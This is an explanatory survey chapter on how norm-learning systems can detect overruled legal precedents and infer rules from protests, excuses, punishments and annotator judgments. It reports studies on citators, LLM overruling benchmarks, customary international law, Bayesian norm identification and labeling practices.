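A court opinion does not show whether courts still follow it, so a system that learns from opinions must get that information elsewhere. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), for example, was overruled in June 2026, but the overruling is in a different document, and the 1935 opinion keeps its confident wording.

Overrulings are also easy to miss. According to *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), fewer than 1% of cases overrule another, and those that do usually contain just one sentence of overruling language. A learner that missed them would absorb some repugnant rules. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) turned summaries of Supreme Court cases into short legal claims, one of which was that enslaved people are property. They kept such claims in their dataset because a legal fact-checker has to recognize that they are no longer law.

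### Citators

Lawyers check the status of a case with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and labels how they treated it. Frank Shepard invented the first one in the 1870s, according to LexisNexis, which now sells it as Shepard's. The main rival to Shepard's is KeyCite, which Westlaw introduced in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law sells a third citator, BCite. All three companies employ legal editors to analyze the later decisions (Demir and Canbaz, *Validate Your Authority*, 2026). A colored signal beside each case summarizes the result.

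LexisNexis (2026), in *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®*, compared the signals on 1,000 cases about the admissibility of evidence.

| Signal | Meaning | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer good law | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Orange | Validity questioned | 0.8% | – |
| Yellow | Some negative treatment | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Green | Positive treatment | 24.5% | – |
| Blue | Significant analysis by later courts | 47.6% | – |
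| None | | 1.3% | 77.3% |

The shares of red signals are close, but LexisNexis published only totals, so the two services may have flagged different cases.

None of these signals directly shows approval or disapproval. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, says a red KeyCite flag means that at least one point in the case is no longer good law, so the other points may still stand. Vanderbilt University Library advises researchers to read the later cases, because the criticism may concern a different issue from theirs. A green signal can mean that later courts followed the case, but judges sometimes follow a precedent they dislike, as the appeals court did in *Kimble*. A missing signal is even weaker evidence. Paxton, which sells an AI citator, warns users that when a case has no badge, its software did not flag the case, but nobody has confirmed that it is good law.

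Citators also make mistakes. Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, tested all three in a study published in 2018. He took 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published in January 1984, and collected 357 later citations of them that at least one citator had labeled negative. He then read the citing opinions himself. All three citators labeled the treatment negative in 53 of the 357 citations (15%). They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40 (11%), according to a passage that Filevine quotes in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). By Hellyer's reading, Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

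The sample makes disagreement look more common than it is in everyday use, because Hellyer left out every citation that all three citators treated as harmless. Many of the disagreements concerned mild labels such as "criticized" and "questioned". But some of the errors were serious. Kristina Niedringhaus reports in a review for the website Jotwell that the sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator mislabeled at least one of them, and one citator mislabeled three.

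The citators may have improved since 2018, but the newer comparisons come from companies with products to sell. Filevine released its own AI citator in September 2026 and wrote that the older services routinely mischaracterize negative treatment. Its letter gives no accuracy figures for the old citators or the new one.

### Recognizing an overruling sentence

In the simplest test, a model is given a short excerpt from an opinion and answers whether it overrules an earlier decision. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes this task, with examples from the legal research company Casetext. Attorneys identified the overruling sentences by hand, and the rest were chosen at random. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), models fine-tuned on 2,000 of these examples did very well on 400 new ones.

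Random sentences are easy to reject because few mention overruling. A program that only searched for the word "overrule" would probably do well, though it would wrongly count "we decline to overrule" as an overruling.

Even a program that classifies sentences very accurately can produce mostly false alarms when it searches a whole archive for overrulings. Suppose a program catches 99% of overruling sentences and wrongly flags 1% of all others. In an archive of 10,000 opinions with 200 sentences each, where 100 of the opinions contain one overruling sentence, it would find 99 of the 100 and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

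### Finding the overruled case in a full opinion

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of the overruling decision in each of 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. The pairs came from a list in the Constitution Annotated, a reference work on US constitutional law. The list includes only precedents that a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling, so it leaves out those the Court merely narrowed or distinguished. The median overruling decision, including any concurrences and dissents, was 17,607 words long, and the longest was 116,455.

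Zhang and colleagues asked three questions about each pair. In *Hohn v. United States* (1998), for example, the Court overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945), so the questions were:

1. Open identification: which case or cases did *Hohn* overrule?
2. Verification: did *Hohn* overrule *House*? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true".
3. Reversed verification: did *House* overrule *Hohn*? The correct answer was always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

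| Model | Open identification | Verification | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

With 236 pairs, the margin of error for the two best models is about six points on the first two tasks, so their scores on open identification are effectively tied.

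Zhang and colleagues describe three types of error in open identification. In the first, a model named only some of the overruled cases. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two precedents, and a model that named only one received no credit. In the second, a model named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. In the third, a model named a case that appeared nowhere in the text. For *Garland v. Washington* (1914), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925.

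High scores on the two verification tasks are weak evidence that a model understood the opinions. A program could get 100% on the first task by always answering "true", and 100% on the second by always answering "false". It could also get 100% on both without reading the opinions, by answering "true" whenever the case it was asked about came later than the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the perfect scores on the reversed question, and the weaker ones elsewhere, that models rely on shallow logic instead of legal comprehension. But a model can answer the reversed question from the dates alone, so a correct answer is no evidence about whether it understood the opinion.

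A better test would add pairs in which the later court discussed the earlier case but left it in force. Without them, the results cannot show how often a model would report an overruling that never happened.

On the verification task, GPT-5 answered "false" for 55 of the 236 real overrulings and "unknown" for three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" for only five and "unknown" for 131. For a system that learns norms, "false" is the more harmful mistake, because the system would go on treating an overruled case as law, whereas a person could look into an "unknown". Still, Gemini seems to answer "unknown" too often. It named the overruled case without help 73% of the time, but confirmed the same relationship only 42% of the time when the question supplied the name. Its verification score must therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "unknown" even when it can identify the overruled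 case.

Older opinions were harder, especially for GPT-5. The table shows open identification by the date of the overruling decision.

| Period | Pairs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% |

The 35% is six correct answers out of 17, so GPT-5's true rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. The evidence for a decline is stronger, because GPT-5 got 41 of 82 pairs (50%) right across the two earlier periods combined. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training data that consists mostly of modern texts. Gemini's much smaller drop suggests that old opinions need not be a serious obstacle for every model.

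### Answering from memory

People often ask a chatbot about a case without supplying the opinion. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models from 2023 this way, asking for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 precedents and accepting only the exact year. GPT-4 gave a wrong year for 81% of them, or 72.5% when the prompt included three worked examples. The other models were wrong 86% to 98% of the time.

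Dahl and colleagues also included the kind of control that the later study lacks. They asked the models when the Court had overruled each of 1,000 cases that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 53% of the cases, GPT-3.5 for 82% and PaLM 2 for all of them. Llama 2 accepted it for only 3%, but it tended to reject true premises too.

In another task, the models had to judge whether two Supreme Court cases agreed. All four were wrong 45% to 50% of the time, little better than flipping a coin. The answer key came from Shepard's labels, some of which may also have been wrong.

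These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models of 2023 are long out of date and a system that can look up a case does not need to have memorized its status.

### Tests published in 2026

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer current either, so the scores from 2025 probably understate what the best models can now do. Tests published in 2026 do not show by how much, because they used older models or measured a different skill.

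Demir and Canbaz reused 239 of Hellyer's citations to test models from 2025. Unlike the pairs in the Supreme Court study, most of these were not overrulings, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at sorting the citations into five broad categories, with 79.1% correct. Always choosing the most common category, "limited or distinguished", would have scored 65%. Gemini recognized 21 of the 30 citations in which a court had invalidated the precedent or noted that another court had done so. GPT-5-mini scored highest on the full set of detailed labels, with 67.7%. It correctly labeled only two of the six direct overrulings, but six cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models received full opinions or only the relevant paragraphs, so it is hard to know how difficult the task was.

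One of the errors shows why identifying a precedent's status is harder than spotting negative language. A court corrected a claimant who read the precedent *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly. The model misclassified this as narrowing *Kail*, when the court was only rejecting the claimant's argument.

Putta and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could classify 500 everyday claims about the law as supported, refuted or overruled. It was right 60.0% of the time from memory and 57.4% of the time with web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%, since 280 of the claims were supported. Web search did not help, partly because it turned up cases of little relevance. People found overrulings difficult too. Human checkers accepted only 75% (44 of 59) of the draft claims labelled "overruled", compared with about 90% of the others.

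*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests the newest models discussed here, but for a related weakness. Demir showed models a passage citing a case and asked which of several holdings the court cited it for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding in 37.8% of those items, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so in 85.6%. Jev, a specialized model that returns probabilities instead of text, picked one in 30.1%, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26.2% of the items that did contain the correct holding. Demir ran the text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were inexpensive, so stronger systems may do better. The test did not involve overruled cases, but a model that picks a holding when none fits may also supply an overruling when none occurred, as GPT-4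 did in 2023.

Courts sometimes have to apply the law as it stood when the events took place, so knowing a rule's current status is not always enough. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed over time. They looked for two opposite errors: applying a rule after the legislature had replaced it, and applying the new rule to events that the old one governed. They conclude that a reliable system must treat the period in which a rule was valid as a strict requirement. Two of their setups did this by extracting the date of the events from the question and retrieving only the version of the statute in force at that time. A designer who marks precedents as overruled before training a model would also need to record when each was overruled, since *Humphrey's Executor* is still the right answer for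 a firing in 1950 even though it is wrong for one in July 2026.

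## Using protest, excuse and punishment as evidence

Most communities have no court that can overrule a bad habit, but their members complain when someone breaks a rule, apologize or make excuses when they break one themselves, and sometimes impose penalties. These reactions can show that people hold a rule even when most of them break it. If a nurse in the invented hospital skips washing and a colleague objects, the log records another skipped wash, but the objection is evidence that the staff think washing is required.

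### Habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used such reactions to separate rules from shared habits in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Most people in a town may drink tea at breakfast, but nobody scolds a neighbor who drinks coffee. A man who keeps his hat on in church, where the custom is to remove it, can expect a scolding. In Hart's account, a group has a rule when three things are true:

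- Members criticize people who deviate and put pressure on those who seem about to.
- They treat the deviation as a good reason for the criticism, so the criticism seems justified to them.
- At least some of them regard the conduct as a standard for everyone, themselves included.

Hart called this last attitude the internal point of view. An observer who lacks it can still predict behavior. Someone watching traffic could learn that cars stop when a light turns red without ever learning that drivers take the red light as a reason to stop. A system that copies a log could likewise reproduce what people did without learning what they took as reasons.

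People can hold a rule without thinking it good. Hart noted that they may accept a rule out of self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do. Protests, excuses and punishments are therefore good evidence that a group held a rule at the time, but weaker evidence that its members would have endorsed it on reflection.

### Protests and excuses in international law

Judges have long used reactions as evidence in customary international law, which is unwritten law that grows out of what states do. No legislature enacts it, so judges have to find it in the record of state conduct. The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the method in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. A rule exists only if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance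 *opinio juris*, and it is only an aspiration if there is no practice to go with it. A practice that states don't accept as law is mere usage, such as rolling out red carpets for visiting leaders, which nobody thinks the law requires.

In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice refused to infer a rule from conduct alone. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed between themselves and West Germany along lines equally far from the neighboring coasts. A 1958 treaty made this the default, but West Germany had not ratified it, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become customary law and cited about fifteen boundaries that followed it. The judges reasoned that more than half of the states concerned had joined the treaty or soon would, so they were presumably just applying it, and that nothing showed the others felt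 legally obliged to use the method. They added that states perform many ceremonial acts "almost invariably", but do so out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

The *Nicaragua* judgment (1986) dealt with the opposite problem, a rule that states often break. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbors. The ICJ held that the customary ban on using force did not depend on perfect compliance, and that judges should generally treat conduct that conflicts with a rule as a breach, not as a sign of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, even if the defense fails. The United States had claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbors against attack. The court rejected this claim, but the claim still presupposed the ban on force because self-defense is an exception to it.

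The same reasoning applies in the hospital. A nurse who explains not washing by saying "my hands were full" treats washing as required, while a doctor who says "that rule is silly" rejects the requirement. Even an insincere excuse is useful, because a nurse who lies about having full hands still expects colleagues to want a reason. The excuse is then better evidence of the colleagues' views than of the nurse's.

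The International Law Commission gives guidance on how much weight different kinds of evidence deserve.

| Evidence | Weight as evidence that a state accepts a practice as law |
|---|---|
| A public statement that the law requires or forbids the practice | The clearest evidence |
| A protest that another state's conduct is unlawful | A recognized form of evidence |
| Conduct that is costly or against the state's own interests | More than conduct that suits the state |
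| A casual remark, or one by a junior official | Less than a considered statement by a senior one |
| Compliance with a treaty the state has joined | None by itself |
| Silence about another state's conduct | Some, if the state knew of the conduct, had the time and ability to respond, and had reason to |

A failure to protest can also be evidence against a supposed rule. In the *Lotus* case (1927), France argued that only a ship's own country could prosecute its crew after a collision at sea, and pointed out that other countries rarely brought such prosecutions. The judges of the ICJ's predecessor replied that countries might have refrained for reasons other than such a rule. They also noted that France had not protested when an Italian court heard a similar case involving a French ship.

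### The circularity objection

Critics have long argued that *opinio juris* is circular. If a practice becomes law only when states believe it already is law, the first states to believe this must be mistaken, and it is hard to see how a new rule could begin.

One reply is that states can come to believe a practice is law after they have adopted it. They may start doing something because it is convenient, come to rely on it, and only then object when others stop. This explains the early practice, but the first state to object would still be claiming a legal rule that did not yet exist. The philosopher John Finnis gave a better answer in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He argued that states need only judge that a common, binding rule would be desirable and that this practice would be a suitable one. That judgment can be true before the rule exists. Some lawyers avoid the question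 of belief by looking at public claims instead. One state asserts a right, others accept or contest it, and the rule develops from their responses.

The International Law Commission largely leaves the puzzle aside, because its conclusions are about identifying existing rules and do not directly address how rules develop. A machine that learns norms can mostly do the same, since it usually looks for rules that people already hold. But the puzzle matters when norms are changing. The first people who objected to smoking in offices were proposing a rule, and a learner that took their complaints as reports of an existing rule would conclude that the norm changed earlier than it did.

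A more practical circularity arises when someone infers acceptance from a practice and then counts that acceptance as independent support. To prevent this, the International Law Commission requires separate inquiries into practice and acceptance. The same document, such as a court ruling, can be evidence in both.

### How a rebuke changes the odds

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Their program keeps a list of possible norms and, for each one, the odds that it exists compared with there being no norms at all. After each observation it applies Bayes' rule:

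new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm).

In their experiments, other agents notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice. There is also a 1% chance at every step that someone punishes an agent for an unrelated reason. Punishment therefore follows the conduct about 98% of the time if the norm exists and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the conduct punished multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and seeing it go unpunished multiplies them by about 0.02.

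The program also counts the conduct itself as evidence, because people do something less often when a norm forbids it. If the program assumes that agents set out to comply 99% of the time, a violation cuts the odds that the norm exists to a hundredth of their former value, which almost exactly cancels the effect of the punishment. If it assumes 70%, the violation multiplies the odds by only 0.3, so a punished violation raises them about 29-fold overall. Punishment is thus most informative where people often break the rules, as they do in the hospital.

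Suppose an observer in the hospital starts with even odds that a washing rule exists, then sees ten skipped washes, two of which draw a rebuke. The table compares two assumptions about how often people react to a skipped wash. It leaves out the effect of the skipping itself on the odds.

| | Reactions almost certain, as in the experiments | Reactions occasional (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rebuke if the rule exists | 98% | 30% |
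| Chance of a rebuke if it does not | 1% | 2% |
| Effect of each rebuke on the odds | × 98 | × 15 |
| Effect of each silence on the odds | × 0.02 | × 0.71 |
| Odds after two rebukes and eight silences | About 4 billion to 1 against the rule | About 15 to 1 for the rule |

The same ten events support opposite conclusions, so the learner needs outside evidence of how often people react. This is probably easier to get than evidence of how often staff forget, which the learner also needed. An observer could count how often staff object when someone breaks a rule that everyone agrees exists, such as a ban on smoking in the ward, although people may object more readily to some violations than to others.

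Cranefield and colleagues tested their program on simulated agents that moved around a network of 35 points under hidden norms. After 20 observations, with the violation rate set at 30%, about 67% of the plans the program classified as compliant did comply with the norms, and it identified about 85% of all compliant plans. An earlier method that relied only on punishments scored 5% and 1% on these measures. The comparison favors the new program because the hidden norms were written in the same language it uses to describe norms. The program was also given the true rates of noticing and punishing violations, which a real observer would not have.

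*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) describes a program that builds candidate norms from a grammar and tests them against its observations, so nobody has to list every possible norm in advance. In a simulated robot task, the program found the right norm.

People make similar inferences. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans a scene in which Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table and another in which Avery drops paper in the street. After seeing the violation, participants became less confident that a norm existed, but their confidence rose again if a bystander objected. They also inferred that the bystander personally wanted the tray returned or the paper picked up. Their judgments correlated at 0.83 to 0.98 with models that included both norms and desires, but at only 0.38 and 0.46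 with a model that included norms alone. An objection may therefore express a personal wish as well as a shared rule, and a learner has to allow for both.

Learners that ignore reactions miss some rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built an agent that watched three others in a simulated orchard and inferred their norms from compliance and violation alone. It learned quickly and found 83% of the five norms they followed, but only 32% of the norms it adopted were real. It also often concluded that there was no duty to pay the agent who cleaned the river, because paying meant chasing the cleaner and the others often failed to do it. A complaint from an unpaid cleaner would have been evidence of the duty. Oldenburg and Tan left punishment out of their experiments, but they note that it would provide evidence of a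 norm and a motive to follow it.

### Agents that learn from public punishment

According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), sanctions influence behavior largely by signaling what is normative to everyone who sees or hears of them, including through gossip.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn this way. Each agent can punish others nearby by zapping them with a beam, and every agent receives a record of all such opportunities. Learning then has two parts:

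1. The agent trains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to predict from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in it.
2. The agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and pays a penalty twice as large for punishing when it does not.

In one game, the agents grow red, green and blue berries, which ripen faster when one color dominates. Half the agents prefer red and half green, and all would rather eat than plant. Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier settled on a dominant color more often than agents without it, and collected more total reward. Both groups punished about the same amount, so the gain came from punishing different behavior.

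Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If a few agents happened to plant blue berries early on and zapped those who did not plant, the classifiers learned to approve of planting blue, and the agents then enforced it. The punishments in such a group are accurate evidence of its rule but misleading evidence of what its members want.

Agents also zapped rivals to get to the berries first, so not every zap expressed disapproval. Similarly, drivers honk to warn others as well as to scold them. A classifier trained on all the zaps could partly learn which agents stood near food.

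### Language models in group chats

Chatbots increasingly get reactions in ordinary language. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed each of six language models in 1,000 simulated group chats where the other members followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. When the model broke the norm, the others reacted.

Jacniacki and Bilski measured how often a model made a "repair" (an apology, a retraction or a change of style) within three turns. Rates ranged from 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Models responded to 80.4% of direct callouts but only 61.4% of mockery, which suggests they often missed irony.

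A high repair rate is limited evidence that a model has learned the norm, because a model that apologizes whenever anyone criticizes it would also score well. Jacniacki and Bilski also checked whether a model made fewer mistakes after its first one if it had seen more examples of the norm beforehand. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other four models. Habits from training also interfered with compliance, which across all six models was 99% when the group used informal address and 64% when it used formal address. The pattern matters more than the exact figures, because newer models have since appeared and because another model played the other group members and judged the results.

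### Silence taken for consent

Vinitsky and colleagues count every missed chance to punish as approval. In their driving example, an "approval event" is any moment when a driver could honk at another car but doesn't. This simplifies the arithmetic but ignores most of the International Law Commission's questions about silence. A driver may not have noticed the other car or may not care what it did, and a junior nurse who sees a surgeon skip handwashing may be afraid to speak.

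Olson and Forbus describe a more cautious approach. In their example, a child visiting a restaurant for the first time sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, looks around for disapproval and finds none. The child cannot tell whether throwing shells is required or optional. Their method can assign belief to the pair of possibilities without dividing it between them. Even this conclusion may be too strong, since the other diners could disapprove but be too polite to show it.

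Agreement can be as ambiguous as silence. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) simulates a bargaining game in which one player demands part of a sum of 1,000, and both get nothing if the other rejects the demand. The simulated player places the norm halfway between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted, so a rejection at 700 and an acceptance at 600 give 650. The rejection is fairly strong evidence that the responder thinks 700 is unfair, because the responder gave up 300 by rejecting it. The acceptance is weaker evidence that the responder thinks 600 is fair, since someone who thinks it unfair may still need the remaining 400.

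### Rules that few people support

Reactions are most misleading when people conceal their views from one another. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe most others accept it.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented this among Princeton University students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). They asked 132 undergraduates to rate, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they and the average student were with students' drinking habits. The students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at 7.0, whereas accurate judgments would have made the two figures about the same. Some may have understated their own comfort to sound responsible, but in another of the studies the mistaken belief seemed to affect men's attitudes, which moved over a term toward the norm they wrongly thought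 existed, although women's did not.

An observer at Princeton would have seen plenty of drinking and few objections, and would probably have overestimated how comfortable students were with drinking, as the students themselves did. More observation of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake. Prentice and Miller found it by asking students for their own views.

People may even punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves do not believe in. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy held a wine tasting in which participants felt pressure to agree with a group's mistaken ratings. Participants who gave in then publicly criticized the one person who had disagreed with the group. Willer and colleagues argue that people do this to make their own agreement look genuine. In a further experiment, observers took such criticism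 as a sign of sincere support, the same inference a norm learner makes from a punishment.

This suggests that a learner should give more weight to reactions expressed without an audience, such as anonymous complaints. There may be few of these under a repressive government. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure, and argued that it helps explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Public records from before then would have shown far more support for those governments than people privately felt.

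### Reactions that never reach the record

Many reactions go unrecorded. A supervisor may correct a nurse in the corridor, and diplomats may complain in private. In 2009, the International Court of Justice considered whether people living on the Costa Rican bank of the San Juan River had a customary right to fish there for food. The judges observed that such fishing was unlikely to appear in official records because the area was remote and sparsely populated. They relied instead on Nicaragua's failure to deny the right over a very long period. They could do this because they knew about the fishing from other evidence, which a system trained only on official records would not have.

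Objections also become rarer as more people follow a rule. If every nurse washed every time, nobody would have a reason to object, and a learner that relied on objections would find no rule. Vinitsky and colleagues met a version of this problem in a second game, in which agents clean up pollution. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One likely explanation is that once the agents had stopped doing something, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped predicting the group's disapproval, so the behavior returned. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the decline by freezing the classifiers partway through training, but the frozen classifiers could not learn any later change in what the group punished.

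## Asking people for judgments instead of reading them off conduct

When nobody objects to a breach, or nobody records the objection, a designer can still ask people what they think. AI developers already do this on a large scale by paying people to label data or rate a model's answers. But questions that look interchangeable can collect very different information. The table lists five questions one could ask about a nurse who skips handwashing.

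| Question | What the answer records |
|---|---|
| Did the nurse wash? | Conduct |
| Did the nurse break the hospital's rule? | How the respondent applies somebody else's rule |
| Would most of your colleagues disapprove? | A belief about other people's approval |
| Do you disapprove? | The respondent's own approval today |
| Would you disapprove after hearing the nurse's reasons? | A guess at the respondent's approval on reflection |

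A doctor who thinks the hand-washing rule is silly could truthfully answer "no", "yes", "yes", "no" and "no". A designer who took the second answer as a sign of disapproval would get the doctor's opinion backwards.

### Facts and violations

A developer can automate a rule by asking people only for facts and having software apply the rule. For example, annotators say whether a post contains obscene language, and a program counts every obscene post as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this produces the same verdicts as asking people directly whether a rule was broken. They wrote four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule listed three features and banned anything that had at least one of them.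 High sugar content, for example, was one of the features banned in meals.

For each rule they gathered 2,000 photos or snippets of text. Twenty online workers labeled each item in each of two conditions:

- Descriptive labels. Workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of them.
- Normative labels. Workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it, then picked the features that justified their answer.

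The two procedures should logically agree, but workers found more violations when they answered questions of fact. Ignoring direction, the share of workers whose answers implied a violation differed between the procedures by an average of about 10 percentage points per item for clothes and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. When direction is included, the share was higher for questions of fact by less than 8 points for clothes and comments, and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs.

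Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The conditions gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals that workers disagreed about most, but for just 3.5% of the comments. At the threshold they used, chance alone could produce significant differences in up to 5% of items, so the comment results are evidence of a small average shift but tell us little about any particular comment.

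Factual labels still differed significantly from normative ones when the workers giving them knew the context. The researchers tested this because workers who saw the rule might have known more about the situation, and "high skin exposure" may mean one thing at the office and another at a nightclub. In a third condition, workers answered the factual questions but also learned the purpose, such as finding clothes that "could be worn in an office or school setting". For comments, this context raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it, or whether workers gave their verdict before or after assessing the facts.

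Some of the gap may arise because workers answer several factual questions about each item. If a worker answers three questions and has a 5% chance of wrongly saying "yes" to each, a harmless item becomes a violation 14% of the time. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because workers in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. But that comparison is imperfect too, because workers in the normative condition were picking features to justify a verdict.

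Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A wrong verdict could harm somebody, unlike a wrong factual label on a photo. A worker who is 60% sure that a dog is large might call it large, but want to be 80% sure before ruling that its owner has broken the pet code. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly.

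A model trained on factual, or descriptive, labels also learns the harsher standard. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against normative labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and reported violations that people did not see. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. On the comments, switching to normative labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for using a larger model with descriptive labels, though results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

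These tests treat people's direct verdicts as the correct answers. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce human judgment, but a school that wanted a literal reading of its dress code might prefer the factual labels. Balagopalan and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a dataset to disclose the wording of the questions, so users can tell which kind of label they have.

The researchers invented the rules and did not ask the workers whether they approved of them, so neither kind of label records endorsement. Someone who thinks schools should not police clothing could still say that an outfit breaks the dress code. The normative labels are evidence of how people apply a rule, including how lenient they are, but not of whether the rule is good.

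### Personal opinions and written guidelines

Annotators can also disagree because some give their own opinion while others try to apply a standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators should choose one of these approaches and tell annotators which they want. In what they call descriptive annotation, annotators give their personal views. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a single view set by the guidelines. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels that answer questions of fact.

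To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

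Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is low in the first row because annotators gave most posts the same label, so two of them would have agreed on about 67% of posts by chance. The short definition did not raise agreement. Annotators given only that definition seem to have relied on their own opinions, even though they were asked about criteria.

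High agreement in the second group shows that people could follow the guidelines, but it isn't evidence that they approved of them. Such a dataset reflects what the people who wrote the guidelines endorse. Röttger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs such labels.

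A designer who wants to know what a community thinks needs the first kind, and needs to keep the disagreement. Taking a majority vote on each post can erase a minority's view. Earlier studies found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so a majority vote can also label a post toxic because most of the annotators are unfamiliar with the way its writer speaks. Surveying opinion properly is expensive. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

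Even prescriptive datasets usually omit part of the reasoning behind their labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators generally do not record which guideline led them to a label, and proposes that they should. Without this record, a company that withdraws a guideline can't find the labels that depended on it.

### Whose opinion a moral label records

Delphi, the system that learned from crowd workers' moral judgments, shows what can happen when opinions are separated from the people who hold them. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts what people would say about a situation, whether or not they are right. It did learn some fine distinctions, such as outputting "it's wrong" for "killing a bear" but "it's okay" for killing one to save a child.

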